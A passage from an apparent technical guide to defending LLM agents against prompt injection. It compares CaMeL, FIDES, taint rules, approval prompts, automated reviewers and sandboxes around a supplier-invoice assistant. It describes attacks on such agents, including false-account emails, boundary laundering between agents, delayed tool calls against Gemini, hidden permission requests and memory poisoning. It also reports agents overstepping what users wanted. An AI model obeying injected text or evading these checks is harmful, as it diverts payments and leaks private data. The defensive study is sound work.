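emails = search_mailbox("invoices from this week")
for email in emails:
    invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email, Invoice)
    make_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls itself. It starts by searching the mailbox.
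3. For each email, the interpreter calls the quarantined model as if it were a function. `Invoice` specifies the form of the answer, here an amount and an account number.
4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records. The account number is therefore marked as coming from an email.
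5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their capabilities. The policy allows or refuses the call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine every tool call that the plan can make. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a call to the plan.

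Rewording an email doesn't help an adaptive attacker here, because the planner never reads the email. The guarantee holds even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction.

The guarantee holds only if everything the planner reads is trustworthy, including the tool descriptions. In *VIGIL*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which outside providers write hostile descriptions, such as one claiming that the agent must call the provider's tool first. A planner that reads such a description may add the attacker's step to its plan. An operator who connects tools from other companies therefore has to review the tool descriptions before the planner reads them.

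### The supplier emails in this design

The hidden-text email fails because the plan contains no search for contracts and no call to send mail. The company-rule email, which might get past any of the sanitisers, fails for the same reason. At worst, either email could make the quarantined model return a wrong amount or account number.

The false-account email still works, because it needs no extra call and its account number has the right form. The plan also makes one payment per email, so an attacker who emails ten invoices may receive ten payments.

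In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report the same problem with Randori, their own CaMeL-style agent. The attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. An attack on the same task also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, but CaMeL's creators considered it outside their threat model.

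A policy can block payment to the false account, but a simple one also blocks legitimate payments. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses to send money if untrusted input has influenced the recipient or the amount. Under that rule, the supplier assistant could not pay anyone, because every amount comes from an email.

A better plan would ask the quarantined model only for the supplier's name and the amount, and take the account number from the company's records. The policy would accept an amount from an email but require an account number from the records. The attacker could then not redirect the money. A false invoice in a real supplier's name could still make the company overpay that supplier, so someone would have to compare the amount with the order.

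### Free text

An attacker can do little with a field that holds only an amount or a date, but a text field can hold anything. Suppose the employee also asks the assistant to answer suppliers' questions about an order. Under the plan, the quarantined model reads a supplier's email and the company's order file and writes a reply, which the assistant sends. The plan fixes when the reply is sent and to whom, but a hostile email can affect the reply's contents.

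In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) formally models the worst case for such agents, in which the attacker chooses how the quarantined model answers and the answer may depend on everything in the query, including secrets. If the order file contains confidential prices, the developer should assume that the supplier can obtain them. CaMeL can stop the reply if a policy checks the capabilities and they don't allow the recipient to read the file. Leaving the prices out of the query is simpler and doesn't rely on a policy.

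Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and tool checks but never obeys untrusted content. An agent is secure by this definition if an injection can't make it reveal anything the reference agent wouldn't. An assistant whose job is to tell strangers when its user is free can still be secure, but it fails if an injection also extracts a password reset code. The definition covers only leaks, so it doesn't cover a payment to the wrong account that reveals nothing.

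Text can also do harm when a person reads it. A hostile email could make the quarantined model write in its summary that a supplier has changed banks, and an employee who reads it might update the records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that links in an agent's output can carry private data to an attacker.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the content

A planner that can't read a README can't follow its instructions, even when the user asks it to. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL without its policies, the planner found a way around this limit on an AgentDojo task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. It wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The plan's structure was fixed, as the design requires, but whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. Two attacks succeeded this way.

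More often, the agent fails to complete the task. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures occurred because it fixes its plan before reading the data. For example, an ordinary agent that finds an unexpected credit note can look up the invoice it belongs to, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already covers credit notes.

Lin and colleagues tested agents in an environment where tools failed at random and hostile tools returned false error messages. Defences with fixed plans typically completed less than 12% of tasks under attack. Lin and colleagues' alternative, VIGIL, lets the agent try out possible next steps without carrying them out, and a verifier checks each step against limits derived from the user's request. VIGIL completed more than twice as many tasks under attack, but attacks through the tools still succeeded about 8% to 12% of the time. Because the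 verifier is itself a language model, VIGIL is more flexible than a fixed plan but lacks its hard guarantee.

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, are an even harder case because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan in advance that covers the possible outcomes. At each point, the plan calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen, checks the description against an expected condition and takes the branch written for that case. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

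On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved the performance of some smaller open models by up to 19%.

The extra branches also give attackers more ways to misdirect the agent. An attacker can change what the vision model sees so that the interpreter takes a harmful branch of a legitimate plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can make the agent click through to the attacker's website. A policy can check the recipient of a payment, but it has little to check in a click, because the same coordinates might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. The researchers tried to defend against these attacks by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by asking a second vision model, and they designed attacks to exploit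 the weaknesses of each method.

### When a summary becomes an instruction

Many agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent can read untrusted content and return only structured facts to the main agent, which is a form of quarantine. But if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than the raw text, it is more likely to follow an injection that survives in the report.

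Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. The user asked them to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague called Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent summarised the result and passed it to a notification agent in an ordinary message.

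Neither of the first two agents' planners read the planted instruction. But the notification agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the whole message as a trusted request and planned an email to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with an untrusted tool, some request exposes a planner to untrusted text, provided each agent can carry out ordinary requests such as passing one tool's result to another.

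The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and named values, such as the summary, which the planner can use only by reference. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their capabilities when they move to the next agent.

To test multi-CaMeL, the team adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The attacks were fixed, and the strongest evidence for the new design is the rule that the interpreter enforces, rather than the lack of successful attacks in this test.

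### Errors in the tracking

CaMeL's policies depend on its interpreter's records of which values influence others, and Garby and colleagues found several gaps in those records. Suppose a plan sets a flag to true and changes it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips that change and never records that the flag depends on the balance. If a later step sends an email only when the flag is true, the email reveals that the balance is high. The interpreter also treated an untrusted value as trusted after the plan had inserted it into a longer string.

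Another gap is in CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter and doesn't track influence. When a plan fails, CaMeL can ask the planner for a new one. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. An attacker who can only send emails can't write the plan and would have to wait for one with a suitable flaw. These gaps are less urgent than the false account number, but the interpreter still needs the same scrutiny as any other security software.

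Randori runs on an interpreter, and Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that the interpreter's tracking is sound. Randori retries in a practice environment with artificial data before the agent uses the real one. The planner can also endorse an untrusted value, which means explicitly allowing the plan to use it in a sensitive call. Using Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 harmless runs with endorsement and 30 without it. Endorsement also let the two false payments through, so it needs at least as much care as the policies.

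Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation of CaMeL, which checks each call only when the plan reaches it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a model of all the paths it could take and checks rules against them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as requiring that the agent close every ticket it opens. Rules that depend on actual values still can't be checked until the plan runs.

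### The cost in tasks, model calls and engineering

According to Das and colleagues, CaMeL securely completed 67% to 77% of tasks in its original evaluation. Later tests by other teams found much lower completion rates. In *Kairos*, turning on CaMeL's policies cut attack success from 28.3% to 0.4%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to run on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Both teams were proposing rival defences, so they had less reason to tune CaMeL than its creators did.

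Garby and colleagues measured how much the policies reduced task completion, separately from the effect of the plan. On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 harmless runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the same tests, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task wouldn't normally contain, so the plan alone should stop it. Policies matter in the other 47, where the plan already includes the calls the attacker needs, as it does when the task is to pay an invoice.

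Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how isolation without policies affected the completion of harmless tasks on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage completed.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding refusals | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
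| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

The two strongest models lost far less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because their plans account for more of what comes up during the task. The Fable 5 row covers only 45 tasks because the model refused the other 52, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 lost about 21 percentage points with CaMeL in each agent, while GPT-5.5 lost only about 5. A more capable model therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss, and an operator has to measure the loss on the agent's own tasks.

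GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so this benchmark can show only the drawbacks of isolating such a model, not the benefits. Isolation may still be needed, because the attacks were fixed and Peters-Gill and colleagues expect stronger adaptive ones to succeed.

CaMeL also uses more model calls, because the planner writes a program and the quarantined model reads each document separately. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

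Most of the engineering work is in the tools. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its structure, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for output it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool before their agents performed reasonably. Each sensitive tool also needs a policy, written by someone who knows which uses are legitimate. This is a modest job for a supplier assistant with three tools and one recurring task. A general-purpose assistant that connects to hundreds of outside tools would need far more policies, and its developers would have to write them without knowing what users will ask for.

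## Restricting tools once untrusted data has been read (AML.M0030)

A simpler form of isolation lets an ordinary agent read the email and then restricts its use of tools. MITRE ATLAS added this to its catalogue as mitigation AML.M0030 on 29 October 2025. It recommends limiting tool calls once untrusted data enters the model's context, with stricter limits on actions that could do more harm. From that point, an operator can block automatic tool calls or require the user to confirm them. ATLAS also suggests considering user confirmation for every high-consequence action, whatever the agent has read.

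The entry is only two paragraphs long. It leaves the operator to decide which data is untrusted, which tools to restrict and when the restriction ends.

### A check outside the model

The harness can apply the recommendation with simple bookkeeping:

1. The operator labels every source. The employee's request and the company's supplier records are trusted, and incoming email is untrusted.
2. When a tool returns something untrusted, the harness sets a taint on the context before the model runs again.
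3. The operator sorts the tools in advance by their effect, such as reading, writing, sending, paying or deleting.
4. When the model produces a tool call, software outside the model looks up the tool's class and the taint. It then allows the call, asks the employee or refuses.
5. The harness returns any refusal to the model as a tool result, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

The bank can't do this, because a fraudulent payment arrives with the company's own valid credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised.

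Step 3 is easy to get wrong because some tools that seem only to read data also send it. When an agent fetches a web page, the page's owner sees the requested address, which can contain stolen data. The operator has to treat an unrestricted web fetch as a tool that sends data.

Suppose the supplier assistant has also gained tools for saving notes and deleting emails. A reasonable set of rules would be:

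| Tool call | Before the assistant reads an email | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox or open an order | Allow | Allow |
| Save a note for later sessions | Allow | Allow, but mark the note as tainted |
| Email an approved supplier | Allow | Ask the employee |
| Email any other address | Ask the employee | Refuse |
| Pay an account on file | Ask the employee | Ask the employee |
| Pay any other account | Refuse | Refuse |
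| Delete an email | Ask the employee | Refuse |

These rules stop all three hostile emails. The hidden-text email can still make the assistant search for contracts, but the harness blocks sending them to an outside address. It also blocks copying in the supposed auditor from the company-rule email, because that address isn't on the approved list, and paying the false account, because it isn't on file. Rewording the emails doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't depend on their text.

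The rules also apply when the data is harmless, so after the assistant has read one ordinary invoice, it can't write to a new supplier for the rest of the session. And an employee who approves a reply to a known supplier may not notice that it quotes a competitor's prices.

### One label for the context or one for each value

Tainting the whole context is conservative, but the harness can't identify which words led the model to make a particular call. An email might lead the assistant to delete a file even though none of the email's words appear in the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracking methods for agents, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

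*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more precise design developed at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data a two-part label.

The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose the employee and the finance director may read an order file, while the employee and the supplier may read the supplier's email. For a reply that draws on both, the permitted readers are

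{employee, director} ∩ {employee, supplier} = {employee}

The assistant therefore can't send that reply to the supplier. This stops it from revealing confidential prices, but also blocks harmless replies, such as one that only gives a delivery date.

Two rules use these labels:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context and its arguments are trusted.
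- **Permitted flow:** a call may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The permitted-flow rule alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. A hostile email could still make the agent send a misleading message, but not one that reveals data to someone who shouldn't have it.

FIDES tries to keep the planner's context trusted. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES replaces the data with a variable name, as in the dual LLM pattern. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated, but not the subject or body. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can open a hidden value when it needs the contents to choose its next step, but doing so taints the context.

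The planner can often avoid reading an untrusted value by asking a quarantined model a question about it and requiring an answer in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from 200 approved suppliers carries fewer than eight. Neither can hold an injected instruction, so a policy can let such answers influence consequential actions. A manipulated yes-or-no answer can still cost the company money, though, if it determines whether the company pays an invoice.

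### What the labels achieved and cost

Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tool names. They counted 152 successful injections against a plain agent and none when the harness enforced the policies, whether it used one label for the whole context or FIDES. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES allowed 21 because the planner could still open a hostile value and continue.

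Their count of zero excludes some cases that AgentDojo scores as successful attacks, including Slack messages that the policies allow and attacks that only change text the agent passes on.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Whole-context taint | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
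| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than whole-context taint, averaged equally across the four settings. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap grew to 16 points. The exception was travel, where the policies allow many tools even in a tainted context and GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden values. Using o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

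Many of the banking failures occurred because the policy worked as intended. In some tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file taints the context, so the policy blocks the payment. In another banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious from the amount and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. The policy correctly allowed this because the amount was trusted, but it couldn't check whether the agent's judgement was sound.

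A company should expect weaker security than the test showed, for two reasons. First, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks wrote to it, so the labels covered every attack in the test, but a company has to predict where attackers will write. Second, the policies didn't check arguments, so they would let a planner that had never opened the false-account email pay the account number in it, as long as the planner referred to the number only by a name. The stricter trusted-action rule would block that payment, but it would also block genuine ones, as the simple CaMeL policy does.

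SPILLWAY, by Lim and colleagues, is narrower and checks only an action's destination. It accepts a destination if the user named it or if a read-only tool returned it in a field meant for identities, such as an email's sender. It does not accept one that appears only in free text, such as the email's body. So the assistant can reply to a supplier but can't write to an address that appears only in the body of the supplier's message. SPILLWAY adds less than half a second and, on average, less than one model call to each task.

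Invoices are an awkward case for this check because they usually print the supplier's account number, and the check won't accept a destination based on an identity field if the same value also appears in untrusted free text. Even a payment to the account on file would then need one of SPILLWAY's exceptions or approval from its judge, a language model that reviews refused calls. In one test without the sanitiser, a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account. With the sanitiser running, the transfer never reached the judge.

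### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An operator who doesn't want to track labels can instead check which abilities the agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

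Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and also covers actions that change something, such as a payment. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change state or communicate externally

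Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's private mail. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it without any sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should run only under supervision, such as human approval.

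The supplier assistant needs all three. It reads strangers' emails, has access to the company's mailbox and makes payments. It can't do its job without private data, and reading mail only from known suppliers wouldn't help if a fraudster took over a supplier's account. The remaining option is to restrict sending and paying.

An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with web access and no private data, then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because text from the web is still in the context. AML.M0030 instead covers an agent that starts with private data and powerful tools, then loses some of those tools when it reads something untrusted.

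Meta warns that designs following the rule can still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also isn't meant to prevent lesser harms, such as false statements in the agent's answer.

### When the restriction lapses too early

By late 2023, Google's Gemini assistant restricted which tools it called while handling untrusted content, according to Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini*, a security researcher's account of testing it. Gemini could still call its flight, hotel and YouTube tools, which gave no access to personal information, but it would not call the tool that opened the user's mail and documents. This is close to what AML.M0030 recommends, because the limit depended on how much harm a tool could do.

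But the restriction lasted only until the end of the conversation turn. The researcher sent an email that instructed Gemini to act when the user made their next request. Gemini did not call the restricted tool when the user asked it to summarise the email. When the user next typed something, Gemini called the tool and copied a private document into the chat. Google had already fixed a known way of leaking data from the chat, so the immediate harm was limited. ATLAS records the attack as case AML.CS0038.

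The restriction failed because the taint ended while the email was still in the context. A taint has to last as long as the untrusted text, or anything the model derived from it, remains in the context. If the harness summarizes a long conversation, the summary needs the taint too.

Google later blocked delayed calls, and *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, reports that the old technique then failed every time. SafeBreach inferred that Gemini now checked whether a short reply such as "yes" made sense as an answer to its last message. SafeBreach got round this check by making Gemini ask for permission in a way the user didn't notice, so the user's "yes" to a harmless question authorised something else. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated it.

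Even so, Gavish (2026) writes for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve indirect injection once and then stop working on it.

### Taint in memory and files

Untrusted text can also persist after a session ends. In ATLAS case AML.CS0040, a researcher hid an instruction in a shared document, and ChatGPT saved false facts to its long-term memory after a user referred to the document. ChatGPT used those facts in later chats. Anthropic warns that agents can also reload injected text from project instruction files, shared workspace folders and the saved state of scheduled agents.

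*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) therefore requires taint marks to persist across sessions. Under the strict rule in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), anything a model writes after reading untrusted data is itself untrusted, and only a procedure outside the model can clear it. If the supplier assistant reads an email and saves a note that a supplier has changed banks, the note taints every later session that opens it. The assistant can't clear the note by deciding that the email looked genuine, but an employee could by phoning the supplier.

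If applied strictly, this rule would soon taint almost every note the assistant keeps. Costa and colleagues mention a looser method from other researchers, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone. The new response carries only their labels, so it may be trusted even though the original context wasn't. The label's accuracy then depends on the analysis instead of a simple rule.

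Tracking is hardest when the model paraphrases, because the harness can't find the attacker's words by searching for them. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for similar meaning, influence on decisions and links through memory. Because NeuroTaint examines the agent's logs afterwards, it can help an investigator trace a fraudulent payment but can't prevent one. ATLAS's entry on protecting memory, AML.M0031, recommends recording the source of every memory update and keeping earlier versions, so that an operator can undo the damage.

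### When almost every task reads untrusted data

The supplier assistant opens an email at the start of nearly every task, so its restrictions are nearly always on. An operator can either refuse the restricted calls or ask a person to approve them. In the AgentDojo tests where restricted calls were refused under whole-context taint, the agent completed only 20% of the Slack tasks.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how many user approvals each design needs. They compared agents on AgentDojo without attacks, using OpenAI's o3-mini, and assumed the user would approve every legitimate request. The last row is their own agent, Prudentia, which extends FIDES by making the planner aware of the policies so that it can avoid breaking them.

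| Design | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Whole-context taint | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Whole-context taint removed about a third of the approvals, and FIDES removed about three fifths. Labels have a clear benefit in this comparison because the alternative is an agent that asks about everything. GitHub's Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code works much like the first row, running read-only tools by itself and asking before it runs others.

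The number of approvals saved depends heavily on the task. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent posts comments and votes on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages that contain injections. Whole-context taint saved almost no approvals on WASP, because other people's posts tainted the context and every consequential click then needed approval. Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack, while attacks diverted an undefended agent in 15% to 61% of cases. However, the agent never had to read a post to upvote it or comment on it, whereas an assistant that pays invoices needs the information in the emails.

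Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, which makes it trusted, instead of asking them to approve each action that depends on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user may endorse the whole email, including any hostile item on the list. Endorsement therefore works best for short text that the user can read in full, after a normaliser has removed anything invisible.

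### Approval by habit

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The 93% figure doesn't show how often users were wrong to approve, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

A later Anthropic study is more direct evidence. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the agent while researchers planted dangerous commands among its requests, and the testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands. People approving payments at work may be more careful than paid testers, but a company would need strong evidence before relying on that.

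Asking for approval less often helps. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by running it inside a sandbox, where it no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. For the supplier assistant, the rules could let a payment through automatically when the account is on file and the amount matches an order. That goes against ATLAS's suggestion of always confirming high-consequence actions, but the employee would only have to check unusual payments and might look at them properly.

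The prompt also has to show the right information. The SafeBreach attack worked because a bare "yes" could authorise an action that the user had never seen. A safer design ties approval to the exact call:

1. The harness, not the model, writes the prompt from the tool call itself and shows the tool, the recipient and the amount.
2. It shows where each value came from and how it differs from the company's records.
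3. The approval covers that call once. If the model changes any argument, the harness asks again.

Step 2 matters most for the false-account email. A prompt to approve a £4,200 payment to a known supplier looks normal, and few employees know a supplier's account number by heart. A warning that the number came from an email and doesn't match the one on file gives them a reason to stop. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying labels and origins like this, but leave the design of the prompt to future work.

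### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with automated review. Hyrax reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic describes two layers. One scans tool results for injections before they enter the context, and the other checks the agent's actions before they run.

The action check sorts tools by effect, as BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. A language model reviews shell commands and calls to outside services. The table combines the miss rates that BestHub and Hyrax report.

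| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | 0.4%, from 10,000 real requests |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial tasks | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11%, against 86% for human testers | Not reported |
| Separate stress test, 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |

The reviewer did far better than people on the planted commands. The 17% figure comes from only nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

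The stress test covered routine server work, such as deleting old branches and restarting services, with instructions that varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. The reviewer missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked. BestHub's reported rates imply that 51 of these never reached the reviewing model. Many of the 51 were probably file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Sorting tools by effect is therefore a security decision, because improving the reviewer doesn't help with actions that are never sent to it.

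None of these figures measures resistance to an attacker who adapts. The real cases and the stress test involved agents that did more than their users wanted, and nobody kept rewording the planted commands to get past the reviewer. A reviewing model that sees text from an email can also be manipulated by it, as detectors have been in adaptive tests. For the supplier assistant, an automated reviewer could reasonably take over the employee's decisions about emails to approved suppliers, but it shouldn't be able to overturn the refusal to pay an account that isn't on file.

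## Sandboxing tools and segmenting data (AML.M0032)

A taint rule takes effect only after the harness has identified something as untrusted. AML.M0032, which MITRE ATLAS titles "Segmentation of AI Agent Components", covers limits that apply from the start of a run, whatever the agent reads. The entry dates from 25 November 2025, with its latest revision on 31 July 2026, and makes three recommendations:

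- Set security boundaries around the agent's tools and data sources. Methods include API access (making the agent go through a fixed set of requests), containers, sandboxes for running code, and limits on how often the agent can call a tool.
- Limit each sandbox's network access and its use of resources such as memory.
- Build the container or virtual machine from a clean base image, a stored copy of its original software, before each run.

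None of this prevents an injection. The purpose is to keep a hijacked component from affecting the rest of the system.

### Three kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes are much older than AI agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) gives the example of games from unknown developers, which people want to run without risking the rest of the computer. An agent needs a sandbox mainly when it runs code. Suppose the supplier assistant gets a tool for running Python, to add up figures in spreadsheet attachments. An injected instruction in a spreadsheet could then make it write a program that searches the computer for passwords.

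The lightest option is an operating-system sandbox. The program runs directly on the user's computer, but the operating system restricts which files it can open and which networks it can reach. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each attempted access against a profile. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the program a reduced view of the computer's files, processes and network. Both start almost instantly. However, the program shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw can defeat the sandbox.

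An ordinary container packages a program with its own file system but shares the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host kernel. This second kernel handles most of the program's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host kernel. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor still has to get past the host's own protections.

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, including its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that shares the hardware between virtual machines, keeps it separate from the host. This boundary is stronger, but a virtual machine takes longer to start and uses more memory. It also isn't a complete barrier. Schneier (2026) reports in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that the security company Trail of Bits concluded from tests with GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent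 with modern hacking skills.

Anthropic uses all three kinds and compared them in its May 2026 account:

| Product | Where the code runs | Sandbox | What a hijacked agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container with a new file system for each session | The session's own container |
| Claude Code | The user's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The project folder |
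| Claude Cowork | The user's computer | Virtual machine | The folders that the user has connected |

The choice depends partly on who uses the product. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can usually judge whether a command is dangerous. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic argues that the boundary shouldn't depend on the user's approval if the typical user can't evaluate an exception. On claude.ai, the sandbox protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers safe from one another.

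Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default. The resulting 84% fall in permission prompts measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The agent may still be able to read a password file elsewhere on the computer, and then only the network block keeps its contents from being sent out.

A sandbox can also limit the damage from attacks that involve no injected instruction. In August 2026, Willison described a test in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running in auto mode, to execute hostile code about 80% of the time. The agent ran its own harmless-looking code in a folder whose contents the attacker had arranged. In a few runs, it noticed the problem and tried to stop the hostile program, but the automated reviewer blocked the attempt. Rehberger recommends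 running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no home folders or credentials.

### Files, clean images and visibility

The operator gives a sandboxed program the files it needs by mounting selected folders, which makes them visible inside the sandbox. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. For the supplier assistant's Python tool, the folder of incoming attachments should be read-only so that a hostile spreadsheet can't alter the other invoices. A separate folder can hold the results. A link inside a mounted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link before checking whether the location is allowed.

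Starting each run from a clean image removes anything an earlier run left in the sandbox, including a program planted by a malicious spreadsheet. But mounted folders keep their contents between runs, so a program saved in one of them can survive.

Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. In November 2026, Willison released tools that apply the same arrangement to several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

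Anthropic also moved Cowork's local connectors, programs that link the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and some needed to work with local databases. The virtual machine doesn't limit what these connectors do, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

Corporate security teams also objected because the software they use to check each computer for suspicious behaviour can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring. An operator may therefore learn of an attack later with a virtual machine than with a weaker sandbox.

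### Network rules and credentials

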